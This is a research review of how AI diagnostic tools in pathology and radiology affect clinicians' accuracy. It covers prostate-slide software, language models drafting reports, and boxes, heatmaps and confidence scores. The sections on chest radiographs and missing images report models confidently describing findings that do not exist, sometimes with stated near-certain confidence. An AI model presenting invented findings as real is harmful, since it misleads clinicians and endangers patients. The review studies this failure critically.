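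Every slide in this experiment contained cancer, so when the AI was wrong, it named the wrong type of cancer rather than reporting cancer in a healthy liver. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes the experiment as unusually clear evidence that AI advice can make pathologists either more or less accurate. It adds that few studies in the field have followed how pathologists behave when they use AI in practice.

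### When AI flags benign prostate tissue

In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023), Raciti, Sue and colleagues tested pathologists on benign tissue as well as cancer. The software, Paige Prostate, classifies prostate biopsy slides as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it also marks the single point most likely to be cancer. Paige, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed most of the researchers.

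Sixteen pathologists read 610 slides, 420 of them benign. They recorded an answer for each slide without AI, then saw the software's result and answered again. They could call a slide cancer or benign, or defer if they wanted more stains, more slices or another opinion before deciding.

The software falsely flagged 22 of the benign slides, so the 16 pathologists read falsely flagged slides 352 times. On benign slides, pathologists changed their answer from benign to cancer 15 times after seeing the software's result, and the software had flagged the slide in 12 of these cases. A false flag led to a new false diagnosis of cancer in about 3% of the readings of falsely flagged slides. Pathologists also changed their answer from cancer to benign 15 times, and the software was right every time.

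Most of the slides that pathologists newly misdiagnosed contained tissue that resembles cancer. Some had clusters of small glands, others had abnormal cell growth inside the glands that was not invasive cancer, and one had a benign gland around a nerve. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* found similar causes when it tested the software on biopsies from 100 consecutive patients. Of 27 benign samples the software flagged, 14 contained shrunken glands (atrophy). About 22% of the patients without cancer had at least one false flag, because each patient had several samples.

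Some false flags come from the slide or the scan. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the FDA's review of the Paige Prostate software, which was authorised in 2021. In a test of the software alone, the manufacturer attributed false flags to blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts. Another test used three scanners on each of 36 benign slides. The software falsely flagged six slides at least once but, judging by the totals, none on all three scanners. Scanning a slide again might therefore expose some false flags, although 36 slides are too few to show how often.

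### Whether AI reduced false positives

Raciti and colleagues report that AI slightly reduced false positives, with specificity rising from 97.3% to 98.0% (p = 0.02). The FDA, which assessed the same trial, said the software had "no impact on the read of benign slide images".

The two analyses disagree mainly because they treat deferrals differently. Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, assuming that further tests would have led to the right diagnosis. The FDA counted deferrals as positive results, so deferring on a benign slide was an error. It also removed slides so that no patient appeared twice, which left 356 benign slides. By its count, specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

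The FDA's review gives averages for each pathologist. Multiplied by 16, they produce these totals for the benign slides:

| Answer without AI | Cancer with AI | Deferred with AI | Benign with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 69 | 51 | 11 | 131 |
| Deferred | 18 | 364 | 145 | 527 |
| Benign | 13 | 83 | 4,942 | 5,038 |
| Total | 100 | 498 | 5,098 | 5,696 |

False diagnoses of cancer fell from 131 to 100, as Raciti and colleagues' analysis would suggest. Benign readings rose by only 60, and one pathologist accounted for 49 of these. Without AI, that pathologist had deferred or called cancer on unusually many benign slides. The other 15 pathologists together gained 11 correct readings out of more than 5,000.

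Juan Retamero of Paige told CAP Today that the reduction in false positives held for both general pathologists and specialists. But in the FDA's figures, the two prostate specialists did slightly worse on benign slides with AI, one by three slides and the other by six, though chance could explain both changes. The trial is good evidence that this software did not cause a large increase in false diagnoses of cancer, but the evidence that AI makes a typical pathologist more accurate on benign tissue is much weaker.

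The result also depends on the software's accuracy on benign slides. It correctly cleared 95% of them, and this reassurance led pathologists to drop many of their own suspicions. Software that wrongly flagged more benign slides would reassure pathologists less often and give them more bad advice.

### What deferral prevents and what it costs

In 96 readings in the FDA's data, pathologists first called a benign slide benign and then changed their answer. They deferred in 83 of these and diagnosed cancer in 13. They responded to correct flags in much the same way, changing from benign to a deferral in 169 readings of slides with cancer and from benign to cancer in 44.

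This helps explain why pathologists seem harder to mislead than the radiologists in earlier experiments. A radiologist who recalls a woman or orders a CT is also asking for more evidence, but researchers count that as a false positive. If nearly all of the 96 changes occurred on slides the software had flagged, pathologists acted on a quarter or more of the false flags they saw. That is not far below the rate in Kim and colleagues' study, where residents recommended 40 extra MRIs for every 100 false marks. The consequences are milder in pathology because the extra test uses tissue the laboratory already has.

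Deferral limits harm only if the further tests give the right answer, and the trial did not measure whether they did. The pathologists never saw the stains or opinions they asked for. Even with such stains and opinions, the specialists who originally diagnosed the patients classed ten of the 610 slides as suspicious but not definitely cancer.

According to Raciti and colleagues, laboratories can't use immunohistochemistry on every prostate biopsy because the extra tests cost money and delay the result. A prostate biopsy often produces at least 12 samples, so even a low rate of deferral affects many patients. If 100 men without cancer each had 12 slides, the FDA's figures imply that AI would lead pathologists to defer about 17 slides they had called benign, and to call benign about 31 slides they would otherwise have deferred. The software would therefore probably reduce needless tests slightly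 overall, even though its false flags would cause some.

Studies in working laboratories suggest the same. According to the review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, CONFIDENT P (a prospective study of AI in prostate pathology) and related work indicate that AI can reduce the use of immunohistochemistry without making diagnosis less safe. But a pathologist who orders fewer stains because the AI called a slide benign loses a chance to find a cancer the AI missed. This happened rarely in the FDA's data, where pathologists changed from a deferral or a diagnosis of cancer to benign in 12 readings of slides with cancer, and in the other direction in 213.

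Asking a colleague can also keep a pathologist from dismissing a correct flag. Retamero told CAP Today that when an AI result provokes a strong negative response, the AI is probably wrong. In the same article, Liron Pantanowitz described a test of a competing product, Ibex's Galen, at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The AI and the pathologists disagreed about 30 slides, which colleagues and experts then reviewed together. Pantanowitz, who sits on Ibex's medical advisory board, said the AI was right about all 30.

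## Language models that report findings on normal or missing images

A vision-language model writes sentences, whereas the prostate software only labels and marks slides. Some hospitals have used such models to draft radiology reports, which a radiologist then edits and signs. The models can report a false finding even when the radiograph is normal or missing, and can word it exactly as they would word a true one.

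### False findings on normal chest radiographs

In *HalluCXR* (May 2026), Wang and Li tested six models on 856 chest radiographs, 153 of them normal. Five of the models write free text. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports the ones that match closely enough.

Each model received three prompts about every radiograph. It had to describe all visible findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image. A program then searched the answers for 12 kinds of abnormality, accounting for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the results with the original radiologist's report.

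The program counted both missed abnormalities and false findings as errors. Normal radiographs have no abnormalities to miss, so every error it counted on them was a false finding.

| Model | Answers about normal radiographs that contained a false finding | Answered "yes" when asked about an absent finding |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 19% |
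| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 100% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | not available |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 93% |

The middle column combines all three prompts, so each percentage covers 459 answers. Gemini 3 Flash reported something false in about 409 of them and BiomedCLIP in about 35. (Wang and Li give the last column directly only for Qwen2-VL. For the other models, it follows from their overall error rate and their average of sensitivity and specificity.)

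"Normal" here means that a program found no abnormality in the text of the radiologist's report. Wang and Li did not ask a radiologist to look at the images again. Radiologists often leave out trivial or long-known changes, so a model that correctly described one would have been marked wrong. Such omissions could inflate all the rates, but they are unlikely to explain why Gemini 3 Flash had twice the rate of Qwen2-VL on the same radiographs.

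Wang and Li also report that normal radiographs had the most severe errors, such as an invented pneumothorax that could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube. The evidence for this is weaker because another language model judged the severity, and it found errors in almost every answer. Of 38 answers that human checkers considered free of errors, the judging model marked 34 as containing errors. On normal radiographs, it found severe errors in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers, although the keyword search had detected false findings of any kind in only 7.6%.

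Across all the radiographs, the models most often falsely reported common findings (lung opacities, fluid around the lung and enlarged hearts), and they often missed fractures and pneumothorax. A model that has learned which words usually appear in reports would produce this pattern. The pattern is awkward for radiologists because a little fluid or a hazy lung base is plausible in almost any hospital patient.

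### Open prompts and yes-or-no questions

The wording of a prompt can lead a model to report a false finding. "Provide a differential diagnosis based on this image" assumes that there is something to diagnose. A model that responds by listing possible diseases will be marked wrong on a normal radiograph, even if it would have called the same image normal when asked a neutral question. The prompt for a description also implied that there were findings, because it asked for their location and severity.

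Across all 856 radiographs, errors appeared in 96.5% to 98.8% of the free-text models' differential diagnoses, 81.7% to 97.2% of descriptions, and 20.8% to 65.0% of answers to yes-or-no questions. Wang and Li conclude that hospitals should use yes-or-no questions where they can, as the most cost-effective first defence against errors.

Wang and Li's data do not support this advice for normal radiographs. The correct answer to 79% of the yes-or-no questions was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have been wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 20.8% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 20.9%. Wang and Li recognise that both models answered "yes" by default. LLaVA-NeXT apparently did so every time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered "yes" for about 93% of absent findings. If a radiologist had asked either model whether a normal chest showed a pneumothorax, the model would nearly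 always have answered "yes".

Yes-or-no questions helped with GPT-5.1. It confirmed about 19% of absent findings, which implies that roughly 70% of its answers to the two open prompts about normal radiographs contained something false. Qwen2-VL confirmed fewer absent findings (11%), but only because it usually answered "no", and it missed 79% of the findings that were present.

A hospital can't tell from a model's overall error rate how the model will perform on healthy patients. In a clinic where most radiographs are normal, a model that always answers "yes" when asked if there is an abnormality would be wrong most of the time.

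### How confident the models were

Wang and Li open their paper by claiming that five of the six models invent disease on a normal radiograph while "reporting near-perfect confidence". This would be a serious problem, because readers might reasonably give more weight to a confident answer. Their measurements support the claim mainly for Qwen2-VL, which gave its confidence as 100% in 89% of its answers. About 74% of those answers contained an error.

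The researchers could not extract enough confidence figures from InternVL2 to assess it. For the other models, they report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy over all images | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 18% | 0.725 | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 0.411 | 70% |
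| LLaVA-NeXT | 33% | 0.282 | 61% |
| BiomedCLIP | 38% | 0.181 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 0.113 | 40% |

The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy to give an upper limit on average confidence, because average confidence and average accuracy cannot differ by more than the calibration error. If the confidence figures cover all of a model's answers, Gemini 3 Flash cannot have been near-certain on average, although it invented findings on normal radiographs more often than any other model. But the figures may come mostly from short answers, because the models were supposed to state their confidence at the end and the researchers cut off long answers at a fixed length. In that case, the figures are weak evidence of the models' confidence in longer descriptions. Wang and Li did not report confidence separately for normal radiographs.

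Stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether an answer is correct. A radiologist who trusted only the answers that Qwen2-VL rated at 100% confidence would still have accepted most of its errors.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues tested what models do when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 also checked whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Answers that did neither counted as confident descriptions, and made up more than 60% of answers on average.

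The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro described a brain scan with a large bright area on the left side and diagnosed an acute stroke. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. An invented normal report could be harder to notice than an invented stroke, because it would match most of the chest X-rays the model might have been asked about.

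Asadi and colleagues tested which diseases a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The prompt falsely said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. Other models or fairer prompts might produce fewer diseases.

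Two other small changes to the prompt affected the results. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. The models acknowledged that the image was missing more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but this difference disappeared when the prompt said there was one attachment. Hospital software that sends images to a model automatically would normally use the programming interface, and if a file failed to upload, the request might still describe it as attached.

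Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three published tests without their images. They either asked the questions with no notice or told the model that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model answers as if it had an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess, but they acknowledge that they did not examine its internal workings. They compared accuracy, not the number of invented findings, so the experiment does not show how far a notice about the missing image would prevent false descriptions.

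Correct answers are poor evidence that a model has used the image. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six tests. A small text-only model, trained on questions and answers about chest radiographs, learned which answers tend to go with which questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same collection.

Models can also report findings without relying on the image when one is present. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026) points out that nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model relied on the image or on the wording of the question, so the researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. If a model reports fluid around the lung both with and without the radiograph, the radiograph probably had little effect on the answer. Some false findings on normal radiographs may arise in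 the same way as descriptions of missing ones.

Later models may still have this problem, but there is little evidence about them. In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reported tests of ten models given a blank image, an unrelated image, or a real scan of the right type that was not the one in question. The models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of cases before they were trained on examples where the correct response was to decline, and in 3% to 18% of cases afterward. The trained models no longer described blank images, and their remaining errors came from the scans of the right type. They also declined to answer some questions about valid images. The March and May tests used models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact rates from those tests may not apply to current products.

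No published study appears to have shown clinicians an AI description of a missing image and recorded their response. A radiologist with the real scan on the screen might notice that the description doesn't fit, while a doctor reading only the text couldn't. This is conjecture, and the available evidence on how readers respond comes from reports about images that existed.

### Radiologists who edited drafts with planted errors

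*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment that comes closest to testing how clinicians respond to false findings in prose. The researchers asked one board-certified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CT scans. For half the scans, each reader started from a standard template that described every organ as normal. For the other half, they started from a draft that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers made these drafts with GPT-4 and planted one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, in half of them.

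| | Standard template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median time per report | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The difference in errors could be due to chance. The reduction in time was statistically significant but uneven across readers. Average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds for one reader and from 361 to 322 for another, but rose from 947 to 1,015 for the third.

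Acosta and colleagues do not report the most important number for this question, how many planted errors survived into the signed reports, but their other figures put a rough limit on it. The 30 reports that began as AI drafts contained about eight clinically significant errors in total. If the flawed drafts were evenly spread, about 15 of the 30 had planted errors, for a total of 15 to 45 errors. Even if all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers must have corrected around half of the planted errors, and probably more. This estimate assumes that every planted error was clinically significant, and it doesn't separate false findings from omissions.

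The drafts were also better than a real model's would be, because GPT-4 took the findings from the original radiologists' reports. Apart from the planted errors, each draft gave the readers another radiologist's opinion of the scan. That could have prevented some of the readers' own mistakes, which would have hidden any harm from the planted errors. The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have made an invented finding easier to notice than an omission. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them had co-founded it.

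*RadMatch* (2026) gives a better idea of how many errors a careful reader can find. Researchers planted up to seven errors in each report, and four radiologists looked for them without knowing how many there were.

| Planted errors in the report | Errors logged per reading | Approximate share found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 3–4 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 5–7 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column assumes that the average report in each row had the middle number of errors and that the radiologists logged only planted ones. Finding errors was their only task, yet they seem to have missed between an eighth and a third of them. A radiologist trying to finish a report quickly would presumably miss more. The share found also fell as the number of errors rose, so a poor draft might leave more errors in the final report both because it contains more and because the reader catches a smaller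 share.

The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant. An invented finding is often benign, but it may stay in the patient's record, where the next radiologist will look for it.

### What acceptance rates can show

Other studies record how often radiologists accept a model's text. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, from April 2026, three radiologists accepted 59% of the phrases that a model suggested as they wrote. Their individual rates were 41%, 66% and 68%. These rates don't measure how many of the accepted phrases were false. The radiologist with the lowest rate may have been the most careful, or may just have preferred different wording.

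Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study by Eun Kyoung Hong's team in which five radiologists used a research model to draft reports on 756 chest X-rays. Over time, they approved a growing share of the drafts without revision. The researchers thought this suggested growing confidence and called for studies of how such confidence affects decisions. If the drafts did not get better, the radiologists must have become more tolerant of the model's style or less thorough in checking its drafts, and only less thorough checking would let more false findings through.

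### Studies in which drafts reduced errors

Studies of complete reports are more encouraging, though several involved companies with an interest in the result. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, an investigational product that drafts reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News published the company's announcement as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Subspecialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had begun as AI drafts. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinically significant discrepancies were 45% less common for CT and 31% less common for chest X-rays when the drafts were used.

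The blinding and the number of cases are strengths, but a discrepancy can be either a missed abnormality or a false finding. Radiologists miss abnormalities often enough that a draft could lower the total by preventing many omissions, even if it introduced a smaller number of false findings. A count of discrepancies therefore cannot show how radiologists responded to the draft's false findings unless it separates the two types.

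The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which radiologists started from AI drafts of chest X-ray reports. Their reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and they became more sensitive to several abnormalities. For example, they detected a widened central part of the chest in 90.8% of cases instead of 84.3%. Here too, higher sensitivity could mean that the drafts helped the radiologists see more, or that the radiologists accepted more of what the drafts reported, whether true or false. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that had developed the model.

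EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a smaller experiment in which eight readers interpreted 35 bedside chest radiographs more accurately with AI-supported structured reports. Accuracy counts false findings as errors, so this is more direct evidence of a net benefit, but the sample was small and half the readers were novices.

Evidence from routine work is mainly about speed. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes an institution where a model drafted reports for all plain X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers found that documentation took less time than for a matched set of earlier X-rays. They did not randomise the X-rays, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

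A model built into a reporting system may also produce far fewer false findings than the general models that Wang and Li tested. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports written by AI and by radiologists. They considered 70.5% of the AI's reports acceptable and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found false findings in 11.3% of ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports. (The review prints a count beside the 11.3% that doesn't match it, so that figure is less certain.)

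These ratings are not comparable with Wang and Li's keyword counts, but the gap between 11.3% and 54% or 89% is large. If the 11.3% is right, a radiologist who accepted every such draft without reading it would produce fewer than two more false findings per 100 reports than radiologists do on their own. As with early CAD, the number of false findings the software produces may matter more than how well readers resist them. This could explain why drafts from specialised systems appear to help in these studies, even though general models report nonexistent disease on most normal radiographs.

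### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul tested whether good reasons make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reported the study in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they worked alone in one session and had a language model's suggestion in a second, and the researchers randomly assigned the better or the worse of two models.

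GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions instead of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, which received the images, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes this difference to the descriptions, but the models also differed, so the descriptions may explain only part of it.

The researchers rated the quality of each rationale, the model's written explanation, on a scale up to 5. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions if they had more expertise (odds ratio 0.54) or, to a smaller extent, if they felt more confident (odds ratio 0.80).

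Suppose a reader with little expertise would accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time. If the odds ratio of 1.71 applies to one step in quality, a rationale one step better would raise this to about 42%. A reader with more expertise would accept the suggestion with that better rationale about 28% of the time, so expertise would roughly cancel one step in quality. Two more steps would raise the more expert reader's acceptance above 50%.

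In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in the front of her chest wall, which was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, and supported it with a description of the mass that was rated 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first. The model then correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with an excellent rationale, and all five readers chose it.

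The study is good evidence that written reasons influence readers in both directions. It does not prove that persuasive writing was the cause, because the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales to the same wrong diagnosis. A wrong answer that is nearly right is easier to defend, and readers have better grounds for accepting it. For example, the sarcoma suggestion described a real mass but got its type wrong. The study also does not show whether a good rationale can persuade a radiologist that a normal chest contains disease, because the cases came from a teaching collection and all had something to diagnose.

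A larger experiment found no sign that longer reasoning made wrong answers more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images.

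| GPT-4 output | Model's accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The last column covers diagnoses whose explanations were also wrong. For the list, the model's accuracy and the wrong diagnoses refer to the first item. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant.)

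Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether the model gave step-by-step reasoning or hardly any explanation. This counts against Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, because radiologists who saw the reasoning should then have followed wrong diagnoses less often.

The 80% for lists can't be compared evenly with the results for the other formats because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. It was wrong in five cases with the bare answer, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have made some of the seven list mistakes on their own. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

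Correct, fluent text can also fail to persuade physicians. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 should have come much closer to its score if fluent text were always convincing.

### Why a sentence may mislead differently from a mark

A mark gives the reader a specific place to check, such as a loop in an artery, whereas a sentence such as "mild opacity at both lung bases" gives only a broad region. The reader may find a faint shadow there that seems to fit. To reject the sentence, the reader has to be satisfied that nothing in the whole region fits the description.

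Marking the image with a box for each sentence in a report would not necessarily expose findings that are not there. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that software which links phrases to parts of an image can choose a plausible region even when nothing there supports the phrase. For example, a box around the right lung base shows where fluid would be if there were any. Some true statements, such as "the lungs are clear", have no single location to mark. The paper also notes that a model can repeat a false phrase with the same confidence every time, so asking it again may not expose the error.

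If a radiologist overlooks a false sentence in an AI draft, it stays in the signed report, whereas a false mark that the radiologist ignores never enters it. In Acosta and colleagues' experiment, readers using the standard template had to type in an abnormality to report it, but those using an AI draft had to notice and delete any false ones. Inattention could therefore produce false findings as well as missed ones.

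Readers cannot tell from the quality of the writing which sentences to delete. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing images looked no different from descriptions of real ones. A person who writes a detailed, well-organised report has usually examined the scan, and readers may expect the same of a model.

These differences between sentences and marks are plausible, but evidence that they affect readers is limited. Researchers have measured how models produce fluent text without visual support. Song's team found an association between better rationales and the acceptance of wrong diagnoses. Sánchez notes that none of the studies in that review directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. A direct test would use the same normal radiographs for two groups of radiologists, show one group a false finding as a mark and the other the same finding as a sentence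 in a draft report, and count how often it reached the signed report.

Such a test might not favour the mark, because a precise sentence can contain details that the reader can check. If a draft reports fluid blunting the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs on the right, a radiologist can look at that angle and see that it is sharp. A box around the same area labelled "abnormal" gives the radiologist no specific claim to disprove.

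## Interface safeguards: boxes, explanations and confidence scores

Besides reporting a finding, AI software can outline the suspicious area, show which parts of the image influenced the result, or give a confidence score. Developers add these features partly to help readers recognise mistakes, but they could also make a false finding more convincing. A study's average accuracy may not reveal this, because the AI is right in most of the cases.

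### Boxes and example images

A box shows the reader which tissue to check. Software can instead display a typical example of the disease it reports, so the reader can compare the two images. Prinster, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine.

Each physician opened eight chest radiographs and then saw advice from a sham AI, with a box for some physicians and an example image for others. The researchers chose two of the eight radiographs at random for each physician, and the advice for those two was wrong. The table shows how often physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

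| Advice | With a box | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (93%) | 617 of 723 (85%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (24%) | 62 of 238 (26%) |
| Wrong, reporting pneumonia on a normal chest | 6 of 28 (21%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Boxes helped when the advice was correct, but there is no sign that they helped when it was wrong. On the only normal radiograph in the set (last row), physicians did worse with a box around the supposed pneumonia, though the difference was only five readings and could be due to chance.

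Another case, in which the patient had a broken rib and the wrong advice reported a lung nodule, showed the opposite pattern. Six of the 27 physicians shown a box reached the correct diagnosis, compared with two of the 31 shown an example image. *Do as AI say*, which used the same eight cases, suggests that overlapping ribs on this radiograph can look like a nodule. The box may have led a few physicians to look closely enough to notice the ribs, but these numbers are small too.

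Prinster and colleagues warn that boxes encourage "reliance without verification", because physicians agreed with boxed advice faster even when it was wrong. Their measure divides agreement by time. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on it with a box and 23.5 seconds with an example image, while their accuracy hardly differed. Much of the effect may come from the extra time it takes to look at a second image.

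This experiment can't show whether a box is worse than no explanation, because every physician in it saw one kind of explanation or the other. Bernstein and colleagues did compare readings with and without a box and found no significant difference in false positives.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) also compared advice with and without marks on the image. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians who were not radiologists and by a non-significant 3.4% among radiologists. But all the advice was correct, and the researchers had to leave out the one normal radiograph because it had nothing to mark. The result is a good reason to show boxes for true findings, but the study did not test boxes for false ones.

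### Heatmaps that reveal a bad reason

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. If a model reports pneumonia because of something outside the lungs, the heatmap should show this, and the clinician can ignore the result. The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

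Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest radiographs, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

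Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it.

| Model | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The Hospitalist reports that the biased model mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients did not have, and that heatmaps did little to prevent this.

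In one example from the University of Michigan, the patient did not have pneumonia and the model's heatmap highlighted bones, whose density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice such errors and stop relying on the model.

Some clinicians may not have known how to interpret a heatmap, and radiologists might have done better. But even a clinician who understands the heatmap learns only that the model's answer had a poor basis. The patient could still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to judge the case again after seeing the AI's answer, which may anchor the new judgment.

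Many false findings would produce a plausible heatmap. When software mistakes a loop in an artery for an aneurysm, an accurate heatmap highlights the loop. Like a box, the heatmap shows the reader where to look, but the reader still has to recognise that the structure is a loop.

### Heatmaps for radiologists

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to choose a BI-RADS category for each breast on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open a heatmap and a bar chart showing how features such as the shape of a mass or the woman's age had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. Four other groups had every explanation, and three of these first watched a video about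 the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Radiologists chose too high a category in 58% of readings when the suggested category was too high, and too low a category in 73% when it was too low. False findings therefore seem to have been less persuasive than false reassurance, although four suggestions of each kind are too few to be sure.

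The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups averaging only 13 each, which weakens the evidence for a lack of benefit. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment hardly tested the chart. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look diseased. These heatmaps would tend to support a false finding and could not reveal that a model had relied on something irrelevant.

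In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, by Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), four radiologists classified 200 breast masses as benign or malignant, first alone, then with a heatmap from a real model, and finally with the model's answer and its "certainty" as well. Their accuracy was 75.0% alone and 75.3% with the heatmap. When they changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% otherwise. Three of the four still considered the heatmap useful for checking the model's quality.

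The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

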